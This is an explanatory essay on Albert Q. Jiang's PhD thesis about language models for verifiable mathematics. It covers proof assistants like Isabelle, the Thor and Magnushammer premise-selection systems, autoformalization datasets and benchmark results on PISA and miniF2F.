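# Albert Q. Jiang's PhD thesis on language models for verifiable mathematical automation

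## The thesis, its question and the tools it builds on

*Language models for verifiable mathematical automation* is Albert Q. Jiang's doctoral thesis at the University of Cambridge. The university dates it 25 August 2024 and names Mateja Jamnik and Wenda Li as his advisors. The subtitle, "Interaction, integration, and autoformalization", gives its three themes. Jiang asks "how we can achieve trustworthy automation in mathematical reasoning with language models". Language models are programs, like those behind ChatGPT, that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. They write fluent mathematics, but some of it is wrong. Jiang therefore pairs them with older, stricter software that can search for proofs in a narrow logic or check a proof line by line.

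The thesis draws on six papers:

- Interaction: *Evaluating Language Models for Mathematics through Interactions* (2023), on how well language models handle mathematics in conversation with people.
- Integration: Jiang, Li and colleagues' *Thor* (2022), which joins a language model to existing theorem-proving programs, and Mikuła, Tworkowski and colleagues' *Magnushammer* (2023), on a neural network that picks out the known facts a proof step needs.
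- Autoformalization, the automatic translation of ordinary mathematics into a form that a computer can check: Wu, Jiang and colleagues' *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022), mostly on problem statements; Jiang, Li and Jamnik's *Multilingual Mathematical Autoformalization* (2023), on a dataset for training translators; and Jiang, Welleck and colleagues' *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (2022), on whole proofs.

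All six are joint work, and Jiang did not lead all of them. Three researchers then at the University of Warsaw share first authorship of *Magnushammer*, and Jiang is listed fifth. Yuhuai Wu is first and corresponding author of the 2022 autoformalization paper. *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* has three equal lead authors: Jiang, Sean Welleck and Jin Peng Zhou. Jiang's *CV* (2022) lists an internship that year at FAIR France under Guillaume Lample, one of the last paper's senior authors.

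The thesis covers only part of Jiang's work. His announcement, reposted by Omohundro (2024) in *Jiang's PhD thesis*, listed what he had left out, including the general-purpose model Mistral 7B and the mathematical model Llemma. Some of that work fell outside his PhD time, and he wrote that he was "not good enough a writer to incorporate" the rest.

### Formal proof and the software that checks it

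Most mathematics is informal. Mathematicians write it in ordinary language and formulas, usually typeset in LaTeX, and rely on readers to fill in unstated details. Formal mathematics makes those details explicit in a language that a computer can check mechanically. In the multilingual paper, Jiang and colleagues give the example of an informal statement that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two roots of $x^2 - 3x + 2 = 0$ and add up to 3. Readers assume that the roots are different, namely 1 and 2, but a formal version has to include $x_1 \neq x_2$. Otherwise, both could equal 1, which would make their sum 2 and the statement false.

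People write formal mathematics in a proof assistant, also called an interactive theorem prover. The thesis mainly uses Isabelle, which began at Cambridge and the Technical University of Munich. Other proof assistants include Lean, Coq and HOL Light. The user states a theorem and then supplies proof steps one at a time. The software keeps a *proof state*, which consists of the facts established so far and the goals that remain. The theorem is proved when no goals remain. A step usually calls a *tactic*, a built-in proof procedure, and may give it *premises*, which are facts already in the library.

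The result is trustworthy because every theorem has to pass through the kernel, a small core that accepts only a handful of axioms and rules of inference. The rest of the system can be large, and the person or program suggesting steps can be careless, because a bad suggestion fails the kernel's check.

A Lean proof discussed in *MiniF2F* (Zheng, Han and Polu, 2021) shows how a tactic uses premises. It proves that if $a^2 + b^2 = 2$, then $ab \leq 1$. Its single line calls a tactic for nonlinear arithmetic and gives it three facts: the squares of $a$, of $b$ and of $a - b$ are never negative. The inequality follows from the third fact, since $(a-b)^2 \geq 0$ rearranges to $2ab \leq a^2 + b^2 = 2$. The tactic cannot finish the proof without such hints, which in this case a language model supplied.

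Not all proofs are this short. Wu and colleagues recount that specialists have formalized the four colour theorem, the Kepler conjecture and the correctness of an operating system's core, but that such projects typically take years of tedious work.

Automated theorem provers such as E, SPASS, Vampire and Z3 search for a proof without a user supplying steps, but they usually work in fragments of first-order logic, which limits the theorems they can express. Proof assistants use richer logics and offer less automation. Isabelle's Sledgehammer tool connects the two. It sends the current goal and a few hundred facts that might help to several automated provers, then uses any proof they find as a guide to building one that Isabelle's own kernel accepts.

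### How a language model searches for a proof

Jiang and his collaborators started from a step-by-step method from OpenAI. In *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, Polu and Sutskever (2020) trained a model called GPT-f on about three million proof steps from the library of Metamath, a very minimal proof system. Each training example paired a goal with the step applied to it in a library proof.

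Polu and Sutskever's worked example is a proof that $3 + 2 = 5$, where 4 means $3 + 1$ and 5 means $4 + 1$. The search runs backwards from the goal. A useful first step is transitivity, the rule that if $A = B$ and $B = C$, then $A = C$. The goal determines that $A$ is $3 + 2$ and $C$ is 5, but the prover has to come up with $4 + 1$ for $B$. This replaces the original goal with two smaller ones, $3 + 2 = 4 + 1$ and $4 + 1 = 5$, the second of which is the definition of 5. Polu and Sutskever saw inventing terms like $B$ as a major weakness of automated provers compared with people, and they hoped that a program trained to generate text might be good at it.

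The model's first guess is often wrong, so the system samples many steps and keeps the valid ones in a queue. It then has to choose which goal to work on next. GPT-f uses best-first search. If steps $t_1, \dots, t_k$ lead from the original theorem to a goal $g$, the goal's score is

$$\text{score}(g) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \log p(t_i \mid g_{i-1}),$$

where $g_{i-1}$ is the goal to which step $t_i$ applies, and $p$ is the probability that the model gave the step. The system expands the goal with the highest score, meaning the one it reached by the most probable path. Suppose that one goal lies two steps deep, with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4, and another lies one step deep, with probability 0.3. The path to the deeper goal has a probability of 0.2, so the shallower goal goes first. Each extra step can only lower the score, and this tilts the search towards trying many short beginnings before any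 long continuation.

GPT-f samples 32 candidate steps in each expansion. A search stops after 128 expansions, and every theorem gets four searches. This takes so much compute that Polu and Sutskever needed around 1,000 GPU-hours to evaluate a model with 700 million parameters on about a thousand theorems.

The loop is much the same with Isabelle. The model reads the proof state, often with some of the preceding proof, and writes a step. Isabelle then returns a new proof state or an error message, as *Proving Theorems Recursively* (2024) describes. A wrong guess therefore only wastes computing time.

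### The argument for joining the two

Jiang wants automation because it could make complex proofs quicker to verify, reduce errors and open mathematics to non-experts. These benefits depend on reliable output, but unaided language models often write faulty proofs that no program can easily identify. Jiang and colleagues point out in *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* that models sometimes reach the right answer by an incorrect proof, and that this happens more often as problems get harder. Formal checking catches these incorrect proofs. Many in the field also see a need for formal methods; the position paper *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) calls them indispensable for the next stage of AI in mathematics.

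There are too few formal proofs to simply train models on them. *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* puts the largest formal corpus, Isabelle's, at under 0.6 GB. Wu and colleagues put the Archive of Formal Proofs, a large library written in Isabelle, at 180 MB. They calculate that even if OpenAI had trained its programming model Codex on the whole archive, it would have made up at most 0.18% of the training data. There was hardly any text that paired an informal statement with its formal counterpart.

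People cannot easily write the missing material either. Zheng and colleagues report that trained practitioners take about 15 minutes to formalize one competition problem and about half as long to review it. At that rate, their 488 problems would take roughly 180 hours of skilled work in a single formal language, not counting the proofs. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) still gives scarce data as a reason why automated formal verification is hard for language models.

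Informal mathematics, by contrast, is plentiful, but traditional automated reasoners cannot read it. Researchers had already tried to make it readable to programs with controlled natural languages, which look like ordinary mathematical English but follow a fixed grammar, so that a program can parse every sentence. In his thesis abstract, Jiang names one such system, Naproche, and judges these tools "ultimately too rigid to be widely useful", though the abstract gives no measurement to support this. The multilingual paper similarly criticises rule-based tools that translate in the other direction, from formal to informal, because they are hard to design, their output does not read like natural writing, and each formal language needs its own tool.

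Language models already read mathematics as people write it, and they can produce formal code, though not reliably. The core idea of the thesis is that they can therefore use the informal literature to help write formal proofs, while the kernel rejects the bad ones.

One of the two weaker parts of this argument is the step from the scarcity of formal data to the need for informal text, because a prover can also make its own data. Polu and Sutskever compared theorem proving to the game of Go, where programs improve by playing against themselves. A prover can similarly train on each new proof that passes the check, and no human has to write it. Jiang and his coauthors grant in *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* that such methods ease the shortage to some degree, but object that they leave most of what mathematicians have written unused. That is a fair objection, but it doesn't show that provers need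 informal text. The two approaches can also be used together, as Wu, Jiang and colleagues do.

The other weak part is that the kernel certifies only that a proof establishes a formal statement, not that the statement matches what the mathematician meant. This problem hardly arises in ordinary proof search, since somebody has fixed the statement beforehand. But when a language model translates the statement too, it may produce a wrong statement that is still provable, and the kernel will accept the proof. The promise of trust is therefore stronger for finding proofs than for autoformalizing statements, where a person still has to read the translation.

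### PISA and miniF2F

Most of the experiments in the component papers use one or both of two collections of theorems.

Jiang built PISA, the Portal to ISAbelle, in 2021 with Li, Jesse Michael Han and Yuhuai Wu for an earlier paper on language models of Isabelle proofs. It is infrastructure for the thesis, not one of the six papers. According to the project's page, *PISA (Portal to ISAbelle)*, it is an interface through which a program can send proof steps to a running copy of Isabelle and extract proofs from Isabelle's libraries. The name also refers to the dataset that Jiang and his collaborators extracted through this interface.

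The version of the dataset used for *Thor* has 2.49 million datapoints built from proof states and the steps that follow them. A proof state averages 369 characters and a step 33. Jiang and colleagues use all of Isabelle's core library for training and split the theorems of the Archive of Formal Proofs into 95% for training, 1% for validation and 4% for testing. They say they evaluated *Thor* on 3,000 randomly chosen test theorems, but Mikuła and colleagues evaluate *Magnushammer* on 1,000 problems and say these are the same ones used for *Thor*.

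PISA's theorems are ones that Isabelle users have proved, mostly in mathematics and in the verification of software and hardware. This makes it a realistic test of how well a tool would help those users, but it is less suited to testing general mathematical ability. Zheng and colleagues observe that formal libraries resemble software repositories and contain many lemmas that exist only because of how someone set up a definition. They also observe that scores on different systems' libraries are not directly comparable.

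They made miniF2F to get around this. It states the same problems in several formal languages, so that researchers can compare provers built for different systems. The "F2F" stands for "formal-to-formal": the prover receives a formal statement and must return a formal proof. The 488 problems fall into a validation set and a test set of 244 each:

| Source | Problems |
|---|---|
| MATH, a dataset of school competition problems | 260 |
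| American competitions (AMC and AIME) | 120 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | 40 |
| Problems written or chosen for the benchmark | 68 |

The first release covered Isabelle only in part. Algebra, number theory and inequalities dominate, because geometry and combinatorics are harder to formalize.

Results on miniF2F depend heavily on the proof system. When Zheng and colleagues ran GPT-f on the test set with a single attempt per problem, it proved 24.6% of the problems in Lean and 1.3% in Metamath. They attributed most of the gap to Lean's powerful tactics, which Metamath lacks. A score therefore measures the model and its proof assistant together, which matters for work on Isabelle because its Sledgehammer tool is unusually strong.

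Some of the problems are also easier than their sources suggest. When a competition asks for all numbers with some property, the formal version usually gives the answer and requires only a proof that it is right. Some of the formal statements were also wrong. *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* published fixes for numerous errors in the benchmark, but used the original statements in its experiments to keep its scores comparable with earlier ones.

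## What language models do badly, and how automated provers can help

### Mathematicians try the models

The first of the thesis's three themes is how well language models do mathematics in ordinary language, where no kernel checks their work. Katherine Collins and Jiang led the study on this, *Evaluating Language Models for Mathematics through Interactions*. The usual test compares a single answer with a reference solution. Collins and Jiang thought this missed too much, because people talk to a chatbot over several turns and may find a partly wrong answer useful. They built CheckMate, a platform where people work on a problem with a model's help and then rate every reply.

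The participants ranged from undergraduates to professors of mathematics. Each chose one of six undergraduate topics, such as linear algebra or number theory, and tried to prove theorems from ProofWiki, an online collection of proofs. Each topic had nine problems. Participants worked on a different problem with each of three OpenAI models (InstructGPT, ChatGPT and GPT-4), without knowing which model they were using, and could have up to 20 exchanges per problem. They then rated each reply from 0 to 6 for mathematical correctness and again for helpfulness. The study collected 25 entries with 261 exchanges. The platform stored no identities, so some people may have made more than one entry.

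The correctness and helpfulness ratings mostly moved together, with a correlation of 0.83, but there were exceptions in both directions. One GPT-4 reply got 2 for correctness, meaning several critical errors, but 4 for helpfulness. It had the structure of a correct proof and introduced the rank–nullity theorem, a standard result that helps if used properly. Other replies got 6 for correctness but only 3 for helpfulness, for instance because they were long-winded. The first kind of exception matters more for the rest of the thesis, because a tool that fills in details might fix a proof with a sound outline but faulty details.

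The correctness ratings depend on the participants' ability to spot errors. Some participants who had doubted beforehand that they could solve a problem gave full marks to a wrong reply. Such mistakes make the ratings less reliable, but they are also a reason to check proofs by machine, since the people who most need help with a proof are the least likely to catch its errors.

Three experts also questioned GPT-4 at length. William Hart, a number theorist, asked it to prove that

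$$3 = \sqrt{1 + 2\sqrt{1 + 3\sqrt{1 + \cdots}}}.$$

Working inwards from the 3 gives the value of each root. Since $9 = 1 + 2 \cdot 4$, the next root must equal 4, and since $16 = 1 + 3 \cdot 5$, the one after that must equal 5, and so on. GPT-4 instead treated the expressions under all the roots as identical. When Hart suggested working inwards, GPT-4 made hopeless algebraic and numerical errors on every attempt. He concluded that high-school algebra often held it back more than the depth of the mathematics did.

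Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, asked GPT-4 for examples of objects with given properties. It tended to name one straight away and then argue that it fitted, often with obvious flaws, whereas a mathematician would first work out what such an object must look like. Wenda Li was more impressed after asking about Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds how often a random quantity falls more than $k$ standard deviations from its mean. GPT-4 handled several awkward values of $k$ correctly and identified that the proof fails for $\sqrt{2} - 2$, which is negative.

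In the abstract of *Language models for verifiable mathematical automation*, Jiang lists memorisation and flexible inputs and outputs as strengths of language models, and complex reasoning and algebraic manipulation as weaknesses. These findings concern three OpenAI models from 2022 and 2023, and he and his coauthors warned against generalising them to all language models. They were also more wary of memorisation than the abstract suggests. Participants found definitions among the most helpful replies, but GPT-4 seemed to rely on memorised solutions when a problem differed slightly from a familiar one.

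### The order of the argument and the order of events

Jiang's abstract then introduces Thor, which he and his collaborators developed "with LLMs' strengths and weaknesses in mind". They can't have learned about these from the interactive study, *Evaluating Language Models for Mathematics through Interactions*, because *Thor* came out in May 2022 and work on the study's design began in February 2023. ChatGPT, one of the models in the study, did not exist when *Thor* appeared. The study became public as a preprint in June 2023, three months after *Magnushammer*, and appeared in *PNAS* a year later.

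The thesis therefore presents the work in logical order rather than the order in which it was done. This is common in a thesis built from papers, but it means that Thor's success does not confirm a prediction made from the evaluation.

The link between the study and *Thor* is also looser than the abstract makes it sound. The study found that models were good at recalling definitions and bad at algebra and long reasoning, but *Thor* starts from a failure of recall.

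### Premise selection and Sledgehammer

*Thor* addresses premise selection, the task of finding the few facts in a large library that a proof step needs. The Archive of Formal Proofs alone has more than 200,000 theorems. A language model that works like GPT-f must either remember the names of the right facts from training or read the candidates in its input. A list of 300 candidates with their definitions can exceed 10,000 characters, which was too long for standard models at the time.

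Jiang and colleagues found that only 1.9% of the steps their model generated with premises advanced the proof, compared with 28.2% of the steps without premises. The comparison isn't controlled, since steps with premises may come up more often at harder points in a proof, but that alone is unlikely to explain a fifteenfold gap. The gap is also compatible with what the mathematicians saw later, because a model can know a textbook definition and still be unable to give the exact name of an obscure lemma in a library.

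Sledgehammer was already good at finding premises. It ranks the available facts by their similarity to the current goal and selects a few hundred to send to the automated provers. It then translates the goal and the selected facts into the provers' simpler logic. If a prover succeeds, Sledgehammer keeps only the list of facts its proof used and tries to build a new proof from them with Isabelle's own tactics. In effect, the provers serve as a precise filter for premises. The rebuilding can fail, leaving no Isabelle proof even though an outside prover found one.

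A person using Sledgehammer can write the intermediate claims of a proof and leave the tool to justify each one, but the tool doesn't come up with the claims.

### Thor: learning when to call the hammer

Thor gives the person's part to a language model. The change lies mostly in the training data, and the proof that $\sqrt{2}$ is irrational shows how it works. The proof supposes that $\sqrt{2} = a/b$, where $a$ and $b$ have no common factor, and derives $2b^2 = a^2$. The next claim is that $a$ is even, which the human author writes as `"even a"`. Sledgehammer supplied the justification:

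`by (smt (z3) even_power oddE)`

This line calls the tactic `smt` with two library facts, one about when a power is even and the other about the form of odd numbers. An ordinary training example would pair the proof state at this point with the whole line, and the model would have to learn to produce the names of both facts. Thor's version keeps the proof state but replaces the line with a special token that means "call the hammer". Jiang and colleagues make this replacement wherever Sledgehammer can prove the current goal, and leave the other examples unchanged. Many of these steps are easy to spot in Isabelle because they use the tactics `metis`, `meson` or `smt`, which are signs that Sledgehammer was used.

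During a proof search, the model suggests steps as usual. When it produces the special token, the system runs Sledgehammer on the current goal. The model therefore has to learn when Sledgehammer is likely to succeed, but not which facts to use.

Jiang and colleagues compared Thor with its two components, Sledgehammer and a language model, on 3,000 PISA theorems and on miniF2F's test set. On PISA, they gave Sledgehammer alone 120 seconds per theorem. Thor and the language model alone, both with 700 million parameters, could make up to 300 model queries in 500 seconds.

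| Method | PISA | miniF2F (test) |
|---|---|---|
| Sledgehammer alone | 25.7% | 10.4% |
| Language model alone | 39.0% | 24.2% |
| Theorems that either one proves | 48.8% | 27.5% |
| Thor | 57.0% | 29.9% |

The 8.2-point gap between the last two PISA results is the most important number in the paper. The 48.8% comes from giving each tool the whole theorem and counting a success by either, so the extra theorems Thor proved needed both tools within the same proof. The gap is about 246 of the 3,000 theorems. Thor proved at least that many that neither tool could prove alone, and more if it missed any that one of them had proved.

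One of these theorems states that removing the largest element from a non-empty weight-balanced tree, a way of storing data in order, reduces the tree's size by one. Sledgehammer could not prove this directly. In Thor's proof, the language model chose a suitable form of induction and simplified the resulting cases, and Sledgehammer then found the facts needed to prove what was left. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) reports the same pattern in a later system for verifying software. When that system's model-guided search fails to finish a proof, it has often still reduced the goal to something that Sledgehammer can solve, even where Sledgehammer could not solve the original.

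Thor's advantage was largest on proofs that needed many premises. It did about as well as the plain language model on proofs with at most one premise, but found several times as many proofs when the list of premises was longer. On miniF2F, it led pooling by only 2.4 points, or about six problems, possibly because competition problems depend less on obscure library facts.

A variant of Thor suggests that relabelling matters less than having the hammer available during the search. Jiang and colleagues trained a model on the original proof steps. Whenever the model wrote a step with one of the telltale tactics, the system discarded any premises the model had named and called Sledgehammer. This version proved 55.4% of the PISA theorems, only 1.6 percentage points fewer than Thor.

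### Magnushammer: a learned choice of premises

Sledgehammer's initial ranking of facts is a weak point. It relies on hand-written rules and older machine learning, and the outside provers often fail because they get too few facts or too many. Adding computing power soon stops helping. Mikuła and colleagues built Magnushammer, which does not use the outside provers. A neural network chooses the facts, and Isabelle's own tactics try to use them.

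The network first turns the proof state into a vector, a list of numbers, and compares it with stored vectors for the 30,000 to 50,000 facts typically available. It keeps the 1,024 facts whose vectors point in the most similar direction. In a second pass, it processes the proof state together with each of these facts and estimates the probability that the fact is relevant. This is more accurate than comparing vectors, but too slow to be practical for the whole library.

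To train the first pass, Mikuła and colleagues used pairs of a proof state $q$ and a fact $k_+$ that a proof had used there. They compared each such fact with others, $k_1, k_2, \dots$, that the proof had not used. If $s$ is the similarity of two vectors, training pushes this fraction towards 1:

$$\frac{e^{s(q,k_+)/\tau}}{e^{s(q,k_+)/\tau} + \sum_i e^{s(q,k_i)/\tau}}$$

The constant $\tau$, set to 0.07, magnifies small differences. If the right fact has a similarity of 0.5 and a single wrong one has 0.4, the fraction is about 0.81. Three quarters of the 4.4 million training pairs came from proofs generated by Sledgehammer, so Magnushammer learned partly from the tool it was meant to outperform. But it did not depend on those proofs, since a smaller model trained only on human proofs lost about two points.

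Magnushammer tries to prove a theorem by running each of 36 tactics with the top-ranked fact, then with the top two, the top four, and so on. It uses 14 list lengths and allows two seconds per attempt, for a total of roughly 1,000 seconds of tactic time, which Mikuła and colleagues call a computational budget of 1,000. They calculate Sledgehammer's budget by multiplying its time limit by an assumed ten processor cores. The two budgets are only roughly comparable, and Magnushammer's leaves out the neural network's running time.

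At a budget of 1,000, Magnushammer proved 59.5% of the PISA problems in a single step, against Sledgehammer's 38.3%. It also stayed ahead at much smaller budgets. Sledgehammer's score is far above the 25.7% reported in *Thor*, probably because Mikuła and colleagues ran it under several settings and counted every problem that any run solved. This stronger baseline makes Magnushammer's lead more convincing. With keyword search in place of the network, the score was only 30.6%, so the network had learned to do more than spot shared words.

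Magnushammer's proofs tend to be clumsier. For one theorem in algebra that both tools proved, Sledgehammer's proof uses two facts and Magnushammer's uses eight.

Mikuła and colleagues replaced Sledgehammer with Magnushammer inside Thor, with a budget of 200 for each call. The success rate on PISA rose from 57.0% to 71.0%, even though they used a much smaller language model. Better premises may not account for the whole gain. In the original Thor, a hammer call either proves the current goal or achieves nothing, while a call to Magnushammer can also return up to two new proof states, from which the search continues. They also cut the time limit for each proof step from ten seconds to two, because this worked better.

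### PISA after Magnushammer

The 71.0% remained the best published result on PISA until *A Minimalist Proof Language for Neural Theorem Proving over Isabelle/HOL* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) took Thor's idea further by changing the language in which the model writes. Isabelle's usual proof language, Isar, offers many ways to express the same step, which is wasteful when there are few proofs to learn from. Its replacement, Minilang, has ten core operations, most of which correspond to steps in an ordinary written proof, such as stating an intermediate claim or splitting into cases.

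An improved version of Sledgehammer handles the details. It breaks goals into simpler pieces first, and it accepts hints from the language model about which facts to use or avoid. Xu and colleagues translated about 85% of some 340,000 Isar proofs into Minilang and trained models on them. These models write a whole proof in one go, with no step-by-step search. The results below are for a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek with seven billion parameters, ten times as many as Thor's:

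| Proof language and hammer | One attempt | Eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Isar, no hammer | 40.2% | 50.5% |
| Isar, Sledgehammer (as in Thor) | 45.7% | 59.7% |
| Isar, improved Sledgehammer | 63.9% | 74.3% |
| Minilang, no hammer | 35.5% | 44.9% |
| Minilang, Sledgehammer | 59.9% | 72.4% |
| Minilang, improved Sledgehammer | 69.1% | 79.2% |

The 79.2% is not strictly comparable with Magnushammer's 71.0%, because Xu and colleagues used a newer version of the archive and tested on the 2,962 PISA theorems still in it. The original training data for DeepSeek's model may also have included some of the test proofs. That probably didn't matter much, since Llemma reached 78.9% after its developers had removed proofs named in PISA from its training data.

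In the table, Minilang does worse than Isar without a hammer, so the simpler language helps only when automated provers handle the details. The improved hammer by itself adds 18 points to Isar's score with one attempt. Some of this gain may come from the model's hints about useful facts, but the experiment doesn't separate them from the other improvements. In *Thor*, teaching the model to choose premises slightly hurt performance, but there Sledgehammer started from scratch without using the model's choices. A model that is too unreliable to select premises by itself can still give a hammer useful suggestions.

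More recent work uses the same division of labour with general-purpose models. In *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree*, Xu, Ong and colleagues (2026), including Jiang's former advisor Li, built an agent in which a model plans a proof in Minilang and automated provers fill in the details. Using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 without further training, the agent proved 99.6% of miniF2F at an average cost of $1.40 per solved problem. They give no result for PISA. On a sample of 73 problems, an Amazon agent with the same model and Sledgehammer solved 89.0%, while the new agent solved all of them, so access to a hammer doesn't explain the score by itself.

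Efficiency is now one reason to call automated provers. *Thor* needed Sledgehammer because its language model could rarely find the right premises. The 2026 team still considers models weaker at detailed logical steps than at planning, but adds that search algorithms carry out such steps far more efficiently even when models can do them.

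## Autoformalization of statements and proofs

Thor and Magnushammer both need a theorem already stated in Isabelle. The last theme of the thesis is how to translate mathematics as people write it into Isabelle, both single statements and whole proofs.

### Translating competition problems

Wu and colleagues translated statements by prompting Codex, without training a model for the task. The prompt contained a few informal statements with their Isabelle translations, followed by a new statement for Codex to translate. For questions with a numerical answer, they added the answer to the end of the question so that there was something to prove.

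In one success, Codex formalized a problem from the 1987 International Mathematical Olympiad, which was to prove that no function $f$ from the non-negative integers to themselves satisfies $f(f(n)) = n + 1987$ for every $n$. Codex declared `f :: "nat ⇒ nat"`, assumed `"∀n. f (f n) = n + 1987"` and gave `False` as the conclusion. The problem doesn't mention contradiction, so Codex had to restate the claim that no such function exists as the claim that assuming such a function leads to a contradiction.

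Codex failed to translate a problem about finding $f(12) - f(2)$ for a linear function with $f(6) - f(2) = 12$. It wrote `linear f`, which Wu and colleagues say it made up, and didn't state that $f(x)$ has the form $ax + b$. When they added a loosely related example to the prompt that explained what a line is, Codex translated the problem perfectly.

They then checked 150 translations of school competition problems by hand and found that 38 (25.3%) were perfect. The most common fault, in 46 cases, was failing to match an informal phrase to Isabelle's definition, such as "the greatest possible value" to the function for a maximum. Codex misapplied functions in 35 cases and left out or garbled assumptions in 26. Only 20 cases were syntax or type errors, so Isabelle's parser catches few of the mistakes. In a larger batch of 3,908 translations, 86% were well-formed.

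### Practising on imperfect translations

Wu and colleagues used the 3,363 well-formed translations as practice problems for Thor. They applied expert iteration, which adds the checked proofs from each round to the training data for the next version of the prover. Thor proved 782 of the translated statements at first and 1,011 after retraining. Its score on miniF2F's test set rose from 29.9% to 34.0% after one round and to 35.2% after two, a total gain of 13 problems out of 244.

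Most of the translations were probably wrong, but Thor could still learn from them because a mistranslated statement can still be a true theorem. In another problem from the paper, some girls line up in rows of eight with seven left over, and the task is to find how many would be left over in rows of four. A faithful formalization assumes that $n \bmod 8 = 7$ and concludes that $n \bmod 4 = 3$. If a model miscopied the first remainder as 3, the resulting theorem would still be true, and Thor could learn just as much about remainders from its proof, although the proof would establish nothing about the original problem.

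Expert iteration needs theorems with valid proofs, and Isabelle guarantees that the proofs are valid. False translations only waste search time, because Thor cannot prove them. Translations with contradictory assumptions are a bigger problem, because anything follows from a contradiction and the model learns little from the proof. The abstract of *Language models for verifiable mathematical automation* cites the improvement in proof search as validation that autoformalization is useful. The improvement does support its use for producing training data, but the experiment doesn't show that anyone could rely on a translation to check a particular piece of mathematics.

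### MMA: translating backwards

Prompting works best when the examples resemble the new statement, which is hard to arrange across all of mathematics. The alternative is to train a model specifically to translate, but this requires many pairs of informal and formal statements, which are scarce. In *Multi-language Diversity Benefits Autoformalization*, the published version of the multilingual paper, Jiang, Li and Jamnik made such pairs by translating existing formal statements into English.

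Translating formal statements into informal ones is easier than the reverse because a formal statement contains everything its informal version needs and English allows many acceptable phrasings. Jiang and his coauthors cite an earlier test on 371 university-level problems, in which Codex correctly translated 62.3% from formal to informal and 13.4% from informal to formal.

Translating from formal statements into English also puts most of the errors in the training inputs, where they do less harm. A model learning to formalize takes the machine-written English as input and learns to produce the original formal statement. That statement is always well-formed, even when the English is flawed, because it comes from a library that a proof assistant has checked.

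The MMA dataset consists of GPT-4's translations of 244,000 statements from Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs and 88,000 from Lean's main library, which cost about $3,500 to produce. In a sample of 100 translations from each library, 81 of the Isabelle ones and 67 of the Lean ones were fully correct. The most common mistake was misreading a concept. For example, GPT-4 described one type of number as including both positive and negative infinity, when the library's definition includes only positive infinity.

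Jiang and colleagues then trained two open models, LLaMA with 33 billion parameters and Mistral with seven billion, on one formal language or on both. Two experts rated translations of 50 problems from miniF2F and 50 from ProofNet, a set of undergraduate exercises, without knowing which model had written them. The table gives the share that needed at most trivial correction:

| Training data | LLaMA, Isabelle | LLaMA, Lean | Mistral, Isabelle | Mistral, Lean |
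|---|---|---|---|---|
| No MMA data | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Target language only | 6% | 10% | 20% | 26% |
| Both languages | 18% | 16% | 29% | 31% |

All the training runs had the same number of steps, so the models trained on both languages did better despite seeing less of each. The experts also scored the effort needed to correct each translation, from 0 (none) to 4 (at least as much as starting afresh). Adding Lean data lowered the average for Isabelle from 2.79 to 2.42. Adding Isabelle data lowered the average for Lean from 2.67 to 2.50, but the 95% confidence intervals for Lean overlap, so the evidence of a benefit is weaker there. Even the best averages lie between "moderate" and "significant" correction, so these models could at most assist an expert.

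### Faithfulness

The MMA experiments also showed that the compilation rate, the share of translations whose syntax and types the proof assistant accepts, can be a misleading measure of quality. On miniF2F, 36% of the statements compiled when the model was trained on Isabelle alone and 24% when the training data also included Lean, but the experts found the second model's statements better. Isabelle accepts statements whose variables have no declared type, and the model trained on Isabelle alone produced many of those.

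Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization*, distinguish the criterion for when an informal and a formal statement are equivalent from the check that a computer runs, which only approximates that criterion. Compilation is a very weak check. A common alternative is to ask a language model whether the two statements match, but its answers can also be badly wrong. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, found that an automated judge accepted 97% of one translator's output on miniF2F, while human reviewers accepted 66%.

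They also ran a translator and a prover together, giving the pair only the informal problems, as in a competition. The Kimina translator and a small Kimina prover produced checked proofs for 60.2% of the test problems. The score fell to 35.2% when proofs of greatly simplified versions got no credit. Much of this drop was due to the benchmark, whose formal and informal statements differed in more than half of the problems. On a corrected version of miniF2F, the stricter score was 58.6%.

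Translation has since improved greatly. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026) tested systems on 227 university-level statements and accepted a translation only if it compiled in Lean and two language models judged it faithful. The paper's own tool-using agent produced translations that compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but only 57.7% were also judged faithful. Human review confirmed that most of the gap came from real translation errors. In a later test with GPT-5.2 as the judge, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each reached 83%, compared with 21% for GPT-5.2 itself in a single attempt.

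Even the 83% is probably too low, because a further review of 54 rejected translations by the two newer models found real errors in only four. Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the reviewers, so it partly assessed its own work, but Zhang and colleagues had validated the review procedure against human labels. The best models now usually translate a single statement at this level faithfully.

### Draft, Sketch, and Prove

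*Draft, Sketch, and Prove* translates proofs but does not need to translate statements, because each theorem comes with a formal statement as well as an informal one. One of its examples is the claim that $10a \leq 28a^2 + 1$ for every real number $a$.

In the drafting stage, a person or a language model writes an informal proof. The draft here completes the square. Since no square is negative,

$$0 \leq \left(a - \tfrac{5}{28}\right)^2 = a^2 - \tfrac{10}{28}a + \left(\tfrac{5}{28}\right)^2.$$

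Multiplying by 28 gives $0 \leq 28a^2 - 10a + \frac{25}{28}$, and the result follows because $\frac{25}{28}$ is less than 1.

Codex then turns the draft into a formal proof sketch. It receives both versions of the statement, the draft and three worked examples of other problems. The sketch for this theorem breaks the proof of $0 \leq 28a^2 - 10a + 1$ into five intermediate claims that follow the draft, beginning with the expansion of the square. Sentences from the draft appear as comments above the matching claims. A placeholder marks where each justification should go, so Codex doesn't have to invent the details that the draft skips.

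In the last stage, an automated prover tries to fill every gap, first with 11 common Isabelle tactics and then with Sledgehammer. If it succeeds, Isabelle can check the complete proof. If a single gap stays open, the attempt fails. Jiang and colleagues allowed 100 sketches per problem and got these results on miniF2F's test set:

| Method | Problems proved |
|---|---|
| Automated prover alone | 20.9% |
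| Thor after expert iteration | 35.2% |
| Full method, human drafts | 39.3% |
| Full method, drafts by Minerva (540 billion parameters) | 38.9% |
| Without informal drafts | 34.0% |
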